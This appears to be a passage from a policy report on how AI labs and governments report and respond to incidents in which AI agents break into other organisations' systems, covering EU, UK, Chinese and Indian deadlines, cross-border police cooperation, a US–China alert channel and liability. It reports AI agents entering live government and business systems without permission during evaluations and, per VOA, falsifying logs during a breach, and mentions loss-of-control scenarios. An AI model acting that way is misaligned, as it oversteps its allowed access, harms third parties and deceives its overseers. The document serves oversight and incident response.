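NIS2 doesn't list AI labs as a sector, but it covers cloud and data-centre providers. For these companies, the Commission's 2024 implementing rules count the theft of trade secrets as a significant incident. A lab would usually want to treat its unreleased weights as a trade secret. If it also runs a cloud business in the EU, it might have to report the theft of those weights within 24 hours, four days before the code's deadline. A lab that only rents computers from a cloud provider has a better argument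 that it is outside the directive.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most organisations that handle personal data in the EU. They must tell a data-protection regulator about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. They can send the details in stages if they don't yet have all the facts. The regulation also covers accidental breaches, so a breach may have to be reported even if no human attacked the organisation. A lab would have to report a breach if an intruder copied its users' conversations. If the lab's agent took customer records from another company, that company would have to make the report.

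The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules, which began to apply on 11 September 2026, cover makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. If someone is actively exploiting a flaw in a product, its maker must warn a national incident team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to a severe incident that affects the product's security. The rules could cover a lab's downloadable coding tool, or a flaw that an agent exploited in another company's software.

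Under the Act, the duty to report a flaw depends on evidence that a "malicious actor" exploited it. If an AI agent exploited it without instructions, the maker could argue that there was no malicious actor. Reporting the flaw is still sensible, because other users face the same danger and the next intruder to find it might well be malicious.

One incident in Europe could therefore require separate reports under several laws. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single online entry point, run by ENISA, for reports under NIS2, the GDPR and some other EU laws. The proposal left out reports to the AI Office, so a lab would still have to send those separately. It would also give organisations 96 hours instead of 72 to report a personal data breach, and would require reports only for high-risk breaches. A lab should keep to the 72-hour deadline unless it has confirmed that the change is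 in force.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's 72-hour rule after leaving the EU, so a lab or victim must tell the UK's data-protection regulator about a breach that puts people at risk. The UK has no equivalent of Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, so a lab whose agent broke into a British company and touched no personal data would generally have no duty to tell the government.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules for essential services and their suppliers. As introduced in November 2025, it would require organisations to send a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours, both to their regulator and to the National Cyber Security Centre. It would also extend the rules to large data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. Mondaq still described it as a pending bill in July 2026. After it became law,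 ministers would still have to make regulations to bring most of its requirements into force.

The bill sets a size threshold for data centres that companies run only for their own use, so it could apply to a lab with a large enough centre in Britain. It would then cover an intrusion that disrupted the centre, but not a break-in elsewhere by the lab's AI agent.

### China and India

China has some of the shortest deadlines. Under national rules in force since 1 November 2025, most network operators must report a "relatively major" cybersecurity incident to the provincial cyberspace authority within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure must report to their sector's regulator and the police within one hour. An incident can qualify as relatively major if it causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or exposes the personal information of more than a million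 people.

Incidents under the Chinese rules include harm from software faults as well as attacks. The rules apply to networks and online services in China, so a Chinese lab would have to consider them if someone stole its weights. The lab might dispute whether a copied file is a direct loss, since it would still have the original.

India's national incident team, CERT-In, issued guidelines in November 2026 that require organisations to report AI-related security incidents within six hours, according to The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents*. The same deadline has applied to many other cyber incidents since 2022.

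A month earlier, CERT-In had warned that AI agents under evaluation had entered live systems at Indian organisations and read business records that included personal data. A senior official said the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the affected organisations had noticed the access, and the authorities learned of every case because the developer volunteered the information (PTI's *No Major Financial Loss Involved, but AI Agent Incident Early Warning* (2026)). CERT-In's six-hour reporting deadline starts when an organisation notices an incident or hears of one from someone else, so for these organisations it could not have started until the developer disclosed the access.

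### The deadlines compared

The table lists the main duties that could apply to a lab or its victim. Where a law requires several reports, it lists the deadlines in order.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code's deadlines | Lab | Serious incident involving its model | AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU NIS2 | Organisation in a covered sector | Significant incident affecting its services or other people | National incident team or regulator | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month |
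| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Maker of the product | Actively exploited flaw, or severe incident affecting the product's security | National incident team and ENISA | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report |
| EU and UK data-protection law | Organisation responsible for the data | Personal data breach that puts people at risk | Data-protection regulator | 72 hours |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | Essential services, large data centres and some suppliers | Significant incident | Regulator and National Cyber Security Centre | 24 hours, then 72 hours |
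| Australia, critical infrastructure | Operator | Cyber incident affecting the asset | Australian Signals Directorate | 12 hours if significant, otherwise 72 |
| Australia, privacy | Organisation holding the data | Breach likely to cause serious harm | Privacy regulator and people affected | Up to 30 days to assess, then as soon as practicable |
| Australia, planned AI law | AI company | Not settled | Government, details not settled | Not settled |
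| China | Network operator | "Relatively major" incident or worse | Provincial cyberspace authority, or sector regulator and police | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
| India | Organisation affected | Listed cyber incident, including AI security incidents | CERT-In | 6 hours |

Only the AI Act and Australia's planned law clearly require a lab to report what its agent did to someone else. The AI Act also allows more time for a first report than any other rule in the table except Australia's privacy law.

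### Would the EU rules have helped Australia?

OpenAI had signed the European code, and it documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, ten days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. If the breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had to report it by 17 August at the latest. It emailed Services Australia 24 days after that deadline. Still "validating and investigating the facts" would have been a weak excuse for waiting, because the code requires a report once a lab reasonably suspects its model was involved.

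OpenAI could fairly have argued that the breach wasn't serious, since nobody was hurt, the agent apparently saw no personal data, and Services Australia rated the impact as "low". But the agent had entered a government server without permission and written a file there. The code doesn't give a severity score that would settle the question, so the lab would be the first to judge how serious its own incident was.

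Another difficulty is that the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could say that this was an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. The Commission could reply that an agent browsing live government websites was working in the real world. Under its 2025 guidelines, the Act also covers a model's whole life, from the start of its main training run. The Commission's argument would be stronger if the experimental model was a version of one that OpenAI already sold in Europe.

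Even if OpenAI had lost both arguments, its report would have gone to EU officials in Brussels. Article 55 doesn't require a lab to warn the affected party or a government outside the EU. The Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality arrangements, but doesn't require it to. So Services Australia could have left its portal online into September while European officials had a report about it.

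The result would have been only slightly better if the agent had entered a similar portal in an EU country. NIS2 covers central government bodies, but an agency can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. If the agency had read the same email on the afternoon of 11 September, as Services Australia did, an early warning would have been due by the afternoon of 12 September, provided the breach was significant and reading the email counted as becoming aware of it. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September, so under NIS2 the report might have come about three days earlier.

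None of these deadlines would have shortened the 54 days between the break-in and OpenAI's internal record of it. In the 29 days between that record and the email, a duty to warn the affected party directly would have helped Australia most. If OpenAI had been required to phone Services Australia within 72 hours of documenting the breach, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days before the email.

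## Cooperation between police forces and governments across borders

A thief with a fast connection can copy a terabyte of model weights to a server in another country in about 13 minutes. An AI agent that gains access to a foreign cloud account can start working there just as quickly. The FBI can't search a server abroad or order a foreign company to shut one down, so it needs help from the local police, who have to follow their own country's law.

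### From the lab to a foreign server

Suppose an American lab finds that someone has copied its weights to a rented server in the Netherlands. A request for help would normally go through six steps.

1. The lab gives the FBI the server's internet address, the exact time of each transfer, and the size and digital fingerprint of the file. The time matters because the hosting company may give the same address to another customer the next day.
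2. The FBI contacts the Justice Department's computer crime section, which has a lawyer on duty at all hours for international requests.
3. The duty lawyer asks a Dutch counterpart to have the data preserved.
4. The Dutch authorities get the hosting company to keep a copy of the data.
5. The Justice Department sends a formal request for mutual legal assistance, in which one country asks another to gather evidence for it.
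6. A Dutch prosecutor or judge approves a search, and the police copy or seize the server.

The first four steps can take a few hours if everyone responds promptly. The last two are much slower. A committee of the countries in the main cybercrime treaty found in 2014 that replies to formal requests usually took six to 24 months.

Preserving data protects the evidence but doesn't contain the incident. The thief may still be able to download the weights, and an agent on the server may keep running. If preservation takes two hours and each new copy takes 13 minutes, the thief has time to make nine more copies, one after another. Any copy in a third country needs a new request.

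There are faster ways to stop the server. As in a domestic case, the lab can ask the hosting company to suspend it, once the lab has checked with the FBI. The Dutch police can also open their own case without waiting for American paperwork, because knowingly holding stolen data is a crime in the Netherlands. If the host is an American company, a US warrant can require it to hand over data it controls abroad, under the CLOUD Act of 2018.

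### The Budapest Convention

The network of duty officers comes from Article 35 of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. About 80 countries belong to it, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and nearly all EU members. China, Russia and India do not. Each member must name a contact point, available day and night, that can give technical advice, have data preserved and help find suspects.

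Under Article 29, a preservation request must identify the offence, summarise the facts, describe the data and explain why investigators need it. The country receiving the request then has the data kept for at least 60 days, so the requesting country has time to send its formal request. If the records show that the traffic passed through a provider in a third country, Article 30 requires the receiving country to quickly disclose enough information to identify that provider. Investigators can use this to follow a thief from server to server, although they will usually be several servers behind.

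The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, opened for signature in 2022, would speed up cooperation in emergencies. A contact point could get stored data from a provider in another member country without sending a formal request, and members would have to handle emergency requests for legal assistance much faster than ordinary ones. But the protocol defines an emergency as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. A theft of model weights would rarely qualify on the first day, for much the same reason that the American state laws don't cover it. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect and had not reached that number by mid-2025.

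The treaty is poorly suited to control incidents. The contact network exists for criminal investigations, and the Convention's offence of illegal access, like most hacking crimes in US law, requires intent. The Dutch contact point could therefore reply that it sees no crime if an agent broke in without anyone ordering it to. The police can still have the data preserved while they check whether an outsider planted the agent's instructions.

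### The UN convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually extend this kind of help to countries outside the Budapest system. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and 72 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It will enter into force 90 days after the 40th ratification, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2025).

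In early November 2026, the UN Convention against Cybercrime had 95 signatures and three ratifications, according to Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026). Vietnam deposited the third ratification in April, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*, and no other country ratified it in the following half year or so. Like the Budapest Convention, the UN convention provides for fast preservation of data and a 24-hour contact network.

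China has signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime. The United States has not signed and says it is still reviewing the text, according to *Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills*, by the American free-speech group FIRE. FIRE objects that states could use the treaty to pursue their critics. Members would share electronic evidence about any "serious" crime, meaning one that carries a sentence of at least four years, and some governments punish speech that severely. A country could also ask for its request to be kept secret, so the person under investigation might never know about it.

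The same broad definition would help a lab whose weights were stolen, because trade-secret theft carries up to ten years in prison in the United States. But the treaty won't help American investigators if the United States stays out of it. The United States and China have had a separate agreement on legal assistance since 2001, but either can refuse a request it thinks would harm its security.

### Europol, INTERPOL and incident teams

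Europol, the EU's police agency, has had a cybercrime centre in The Hague since 2013. Its staff compare evidence from different countries, help with forensics and coordinate raids, but they can't arrest anyone. Cybercrime officers from several countries, including the United States, also work together in a task force there. This cooperation could shorten the investigation of a theft from a lab by several days if the thief had used servers in five EU countries.

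Europol can achieve a lot with enough time. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented out. This came almost two and a half years after German investigators opened their case in August 2018. Someone who has just copied a model's weights can hide them in less than a tenth of that time.

Europol's emergency protocol for major cyberattacks also covers only incidents that look malicious and criminal, not those caused by human error or system failure. It might therefore not apply to an AI agent that strayed out of a test, even if the agent did as much damage as a criminal gang.

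Since 18 August 2026, investigators in one EU member state have had a faster way to get data from a provider in another. They can order the provider to hand it over within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. Emergencies can include imminent threats to critical infrastructure as well as to a person. The FBI can't issue these orders, but a German or Dutch investigator with a related case can.

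INTERPOL has 196 member countries, including China and Russia. It connects their police through a secure network and can circulate a request to locate and arrest a suspect, but each country decides whether to act on the request. INTERPOL's constitution forbids it to take part in political or military matters, which could prevent it from helping to investigate a theft by an intelligence service.

National cyber incident teams have no police powers, so they don't need to establish that anyone committed a crime. They warn one another about attacks, share technical traces and call hosting companies in their own countries. Many know each other through FIRST, the association that maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, or through regional groups. China's national team belongs to an Asia-Pacific group alongside Japan's and India's.

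After a control incident, these teams are often the best way to send a warning abroad. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have told CISA and asked it to call the Australian Signals Directorate, which has a 24-hour line. The warning would then have reached a specialist instead of a public inbox.

The speeds in the table are rough estimates for a case in which both countries want to help.

| Channel | What it can do | Likely speed | Main limit |
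|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest contact network | Have data preserved | Hours | Needs a suspected crime and two member countries |
| Formal legal assistance | Search, seize and provide evidence for a trial | Months, sometimes two years | Too slow to contain anything |
| UN convention | Preservation and a contact network | Not in force | Three of 40 ratifications |
| Europol | Compare cases and coordinate raids | Days for analysis, months or years for a joint operation | Can't arrest or seize |
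| INTERPOL | Carry requests between almost all countries | Minutes to send, no fixed time for an answer | Can't handle political or military cases |
| National incident teams | Warn victims and contact hosting companies | Hours | Can't force anyone to act |

### When a state is behind the theft

All of these channels work only if the country holding the evidence is willing to help. If its own intelligence service stole the weights, a request would go to the government that ordered the theft. The request would also reveal which server the FBI had found and how much investigators knew. Under the Budapest Convention, a member can refuse a request that would harm its sovereignty or security, and other legal-assistance treaties usually contain similar exceptions.

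China and Russia don't extradite their own citizens. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial.

Prosecutors have a better chance of convicting a foreign suspect who travels to a country willing to extradite him. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, in 2018 and extradited him to the United States, where a jury convicted him of trying to steal aviation secrets. He was sentenced to 20 years in prison, but the United States released him in a prisoner exchange in 2024. A similar arrest after a theft of model weights would do little to recover them, since the copies would still be in China.

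A state that shelters criminals without directing them may cooperate when it suits its foreign policy. In January 2022, Russia arrested members of the REvil ransomware gang at the request of the United States. It invaded Ukraine the next month, and cooperation on cybercrime largely stopped. A lab can't count on help from such a government, because its willingness to cooperate may change within weeks.

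Governments can still use sanctions, intelligence operations and diplomacy. Diplomacy is more promising for accidents than for theft, because two governments may both want to stop a runaway agent even if they don't trust each other.

### The US–China incident channel

The US and Chinese governments had discussed an emergency line before. At a summit near San Francisco in 2023, Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed to take the dangers of AI seriously, and officials from both countries met in Switzerland the following year. The Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology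 as a trap. The idea of an emergency line came up again in May 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

The United States and China held their first formal dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. On 25 September the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's version of the announcement, published a day later, was almost identical but used "AI" instead of "SI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

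Neither announcement defined "incident". InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, noted that the White House gave no starting date and that it was unclear what information each side would share. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This separate project may matter more if an AI system ever affects weapons.

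Since September, officials have described the channel's purpose without explaining how it would work.

- On 10 November, Bessent said each side would use it to alert the other directly to serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
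- A week later, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.
- On 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must stay under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.
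- On 20 November, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that AI should never take major military action on its own. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place. Relations had worsened by then. Washington had tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and on 30 November it warned American firms about growing risks in China. Trump and Xi may meet again in Miami in December, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

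Experts disagree about how serious an incident should be before the US or Chinese government calls the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to a website in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo's trigger would cover most of the break-ins of 2026, while Chan's might cover none.

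A low threshold for alerts would give officials practice with small cases before a large one, but it could overload the channel with reports. The two governments' incident teams could exchange minor cases weekly and keep the direct line for incidents that are ongoing or have caused serious harm.

Triolo also says both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no general requirement of this kind, so Washington might have nothing to pass on. A direct line to Beijing also would not have helped OpenAI notice the Hugging Face break-in any sooner if the victim had been Chinese.

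A line between governments also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a working phone line.

### Older duties to warn other countries

States already have to warn each other about nuclear accidents and outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. They revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, after China had been slow to report the SARS outbreak.

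| | Nuclear accident convention | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release of radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety | An event that may become an international public health emergency |
| Recipient | States that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the IAEA itself | The World Health Organization (WHO) |
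| Deadline | "Forthwith" | Within 24 hours of assessing the event |
| Penalty for silence | None | None |

An event qualifies if a health ministry judges that it meets at least two of four criteria: a serious impact on public health, an unusual or unexpected nature, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. The regulations require a notice for a few diseases, including smallpox, regardless of these criteria.

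An AI version of this test could have covered the Medicare breach. The breach had a low measured impact, but it was unusual, and similar agents could reach servers in any country. If OpenAI had told the US government, the government would have had 24 hours from its own assessment to warn Australia.

Compliance with both agreements has been uneven. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that it came from a Russian plant, and no country accepted responsibility. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger anyone, so a government could have argued that the convention didn't apply. The convention also lets states decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

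The WHO first learned of the Covid-19 outbreak on 31 December 2019, when its office in China noticed a statement on a Wuhan health authority's website. It asked China for information the next day and received some on 3 January, though the International Health Regulations call for at least an initial reply within 24 hours. South Africa reported the Omicron variant promptly in November 2021, and other countries banned travellers from southern Africa within days. A government that saw this might hesitate to report the next variant.

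The WHO can act on information from journalists, doctors and other unofficial sources, and can ask a government to confirm it. A similar power would be valuable for AI incidents, since outside researchers found several incidents at OpenAI before the company did. No international body currently has the authority to ask a government whether an AI agent from one of its labs is responsible for a break-in.

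### Proposals for international AI alerts

In Venice in September 2024, a group of scientists that included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao called for international agreements on emergency preparedness. National AI safety authorities would agree on incident reports, warning signs that call for action, and plans for responding to them. Their statement didn't set a deadline or specify how much a country would have to reveal.

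The 2025 RAND report on loss of control, by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, focuses on what must be ready before an emergency. It divides the response into detection, escalation and containment, and urges governments and developers to agree in advance on who should notify whom.

Other RAND work shows why an early warning would be valuable. In 2025 Michael Vermeer examined three last-resort ways to fight an AI system that had spread around the world: a high-altitude nuclear explosion to disable electronics, a shutdown of the internet, and another AI system built to hunt it down. None looked dependable, and the first two would do enormous damage. Nobody has to consider such measures if a warning lets a hosting company shut down an agent's first foreign server.

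The main objection to sharing warnings between rivals is that they could expose secrets. A full account of an incident could reveal how capable an unreleased model is or which flaw its agent used. If Washington told Beijing about a weakness that American companies hadn't fixed, Chinese hackers could use it. Triolo thinks the US–China channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

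A short notice would avoid much of this problem. It could give the affected internet addresses, the times of the activity, whether the agent was still running and a number to call. The other country could use these details to find and protect its systems without learning how the model worked. The full explanation could wait until engineers had fixed the flaw.

Notices about AI incidents are harder to verify than notices about nuclear accidents or disease outbreaks, because other countries can measure radiation and test patients but have no comparable test for whether someone instructed an AI agent. A government caught hacking could claim that an agent did it by accident. Logs may not show whether that is true, since OpenAI's agents reportedly falsified some during the Hugging Face breach, according to VOA.

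The value of a notice therefore depends on how often a guilty government would send one. Suppose a country finds an intruder and thinks there is a 20% chance that it was an AI accident. A government with a real accident would always send a notice, and a guilty one would send a false notice half the time. After receiving a notice, the country should put the chance of an accident at

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

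If guilty governments sent false notices only 10% of the time, the figure would be about 71%. A country can make its notices more believable by sending them before the victim has noticed anything, since a spy would have little reason to reveal an undetected operation. It can also offer the victim logs to compare with its own, and let the victim's technicians question the lab.

None of these checks would prove that a government was telling the truth, but the victim could still act on the addresses and times. For example, a hospital with an intruder in its systems needs to fix the vulnerability whether a spy or a stray AI agent found it.

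## Liability, secrecy and the incentive to report

A lab that tells an agency what its AI agent did also creates evidence against itself. A useful report covers what failed, when the lab found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use the same details to establish what the lab knew and when.

In the invented alert from Larkfield AI, for example, the times show that the agent was active for two hours and 45 minutes before anyone stopped it. Tarn Payroll's engineers need those times to search their logs, but Tarn's lawyers could also use them to argue that Larkfield wasn't watching its agent.

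### Who might use a report against the lab

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an inquiry, according to Fischer and Presta. They add that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all. The office would probably have asked questions even without the report, because OpenAI and Hugging Face had both disclosed the breach publicly. A lawyer at another lab might still conclude that OpenAI should have kept quiet.

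American labs also face inquiries at home. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Earlier that month, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. Senate committees can subpoena documents and publish them, so a lab can't assume that a candid account will stay private.

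The Super Intelligence Force is designing a process for reporting incidents and is also involved in enforcement. At its first meeting, it planned a committee on law enforcement and consumer protection that would include the Justice Department and the FTC, according to UA.News' *Trump task force to commission report on AI risks*. A lab could reasonably wonder whether an early warning to another of the Force's committees would reach this one.

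Criminal charges are less likely after a control incident, since hacking crimes generally require intent. Prosecutors would be more interested in a report showing that staff knew an agent was attacking real companies and let it continue.

An affected party can sue for negligence without proving intent, though American courts often refuse damages for purely financial losses. Officials have encouraged the idea that labs should pay. Jay Clayton, who leads the White House AI task force, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*). Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, pointed to existing product-liability law (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). Courts have not settled how that law applies when an agent harms someone who never bought the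 product.

Labs may also have to disclose incidents to investors. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, and OpenAI has been preparing for one. Disclosing an incident just before a share sale could lower the share price. But a company that leaves a material incident out of its prospectus can be liable to the people who bought the shares, so a listing also makes it riskier to stay silent.

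Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared disclosed and hidden cyberattacks in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018). Share prices fell by about 0.7% when a company disclosed an attack itself, and by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered an attack that the company had withheld. A company worth $500 billion would lose $3.5 billion in the first case and $18 billion in the second. Concealment probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because companies tended to withhold the more severe attacks.

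Concealing a security incident can also be a crime. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers while the FTC was already investigating an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, the company's security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000, had them sign non-disclosure agreements, and didn't tell the FTC. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation.

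An agent's break-in may not be a felony, so the concealment charge might not apply to a lab. The obstruction charge could apply to an executive who hid the break-in from an FTC inquiry. Making an honest mistake in an early alert is much safer than hiding the break-in, because lying to federal investigators is a crime only if the speaker knows the statement is false.

### The 2015 information-sharing act

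The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main American law protecting companies that share details of cyber threats. It is separate from the agency CISA, which has the same initials. As of 4 December 2026, the act is in force but expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

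The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has lapsed twice, for six weeks from 1 October 2025 and for a few days in early 2026. Congress made the second renewal retroactive, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, won't accept a long-term renewal without a provision on free speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)).

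The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. On 3 December, Senate leaders began moving a package that could combine the defence bill with government funding, though they were still negotiating the text (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). If the act lapses, information a company shared beforehand stays protected.

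The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". It exempts the information from public-records requests, preserves legal privilege and trade-secret protection, and limits how federal agencies can use it, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). To be protected from lawsuits over sharing with the federal government, a company generally has to use the system run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A phone call to the FBI may not be enough, but a lab can call the FBI first and then send the indicators to CISA.

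It is less clear how far the act covers what a lab's own agent did, and no court appears to have ruled on this. The act's definition of an indicator covers attack methods, security flaws and the harm an incident caused, and it doesn't require a human attacker. The flaw in Tarn's server and the internet addresses the agent used would therefore very probably qualify, but an explanation of how Larkfield trained the agent might not. The false homicide tip and the visa applications also fit the definition poorly, because the agents used forms that were open to the public.

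Even for information that qualifies, the act protects a company only from liability for sharing it. Tarn couldn't sue Larkfield for telling CISA about the flaw, but it could still sue over the stolen files. The act also bars agencies from using shared indicators to regulate a company's "lawful activities", but the FTC could argue that breaking into Tarn's server wasn't lawful, so the agency can use the information.

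A lab might try to share only the software flaw. This would help other users of the software but would not reveal that an agent had exploited it. Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse created in 2026, collects vulnerabilities that AI models find and helps get them fixed. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists liability and confidentiality among the issues companies should consider before taking part. Industry groups told Congress in July that the clearinghouse depends on the 2015 act (Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026)).

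### Other protections and their gaps

CIRCIA, the law on critical infrastructure, offers stronger protection. A report made under it can't be used as evidence in court, and regulators can't take enforcement action based on the report alone. Both protections also cover voluntary reports of cyber incidents to CISA. A plaintiff can still ask for the logs and emails behind the report. As of November, the final rule wasn't yet in force.

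California's SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests, but doesn't expressly stop the state from using them in court. New York's final law uses the same narrow definition of such an incident, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). A lab that voluntarily reported a break-in outside that definition couldn't be sure the public-records exemption would apply. If a lab sends the same account to several states, the account's secrecy depends on the state with the weakest protection.

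Legal privilege protects some of a lab's internal investigation. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule covers documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither covers the facts themselves. A lab can refuse to hand over its lawyer's memo about a break-in, but it can't make the server logs privileged by sending them to the lawyer.

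Privilege may not protect a report on a breach, even when lawyers commission it. After a 2019 breach at Capital One, an American bank, affected about 106 million people, the bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant investigate. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing it. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work and had shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit.

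Companies have responded by writing less down. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who work on cyber incidents. They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to write a report, or to leave recommendations out of it. That may help in court, but it leaves the engineers who have to fix the problem with less information.

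A lab can reduce this conflict by running two investigations. One team works out what happened and shares the facts with agencies and affected parties. Another helps the lawyers assess the lab's liability. If the lab were sued, it would still have to hand over the first team's work, but that team could write frankly about the agent without having to judge who was to blame.

### The November recommendation

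On 12 November, a month after its warning about late reports, the Force urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension, according to Shorouk News, which relayed a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg described the purpose as getting AI companies to report serious security incidents. An unnamed official said the standards that agencies use to decide when to act might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

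Other accounts describe relief for a different group. According to the administration's official statement, relayed by CNA, providers of critical infrastructure should be able to come forward "without fear of legal consequences". Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes leniency for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. A lab that ran an AI agent might fit neither description, although a hospital attacked by that agent would fit both.

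The argument for relief is much stronger for victims than for a lab that let its own agent out. A hospital may have had reasonable defences by the standards of 2025 and still be breached by a model released in 2026, whereas the lab can't say that someone else's technology took it by surprise.

The recommendation also leaves many risks in place. It doesn't bind Congress, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and federal agencies can decline to follow it. These agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty, so one that held back for 12 months could still act afterwards unless it had promised not to. A cautious lawyer would want that promise in writing.

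Two months earlier, in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told a House committee that labs should not get "a blank check on liability" and that making them responsible for what they build was the best safeguard (FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked for narrower relief, a waiver for certain conversations between companies about safety. OpenAI had gone further by backing an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI.

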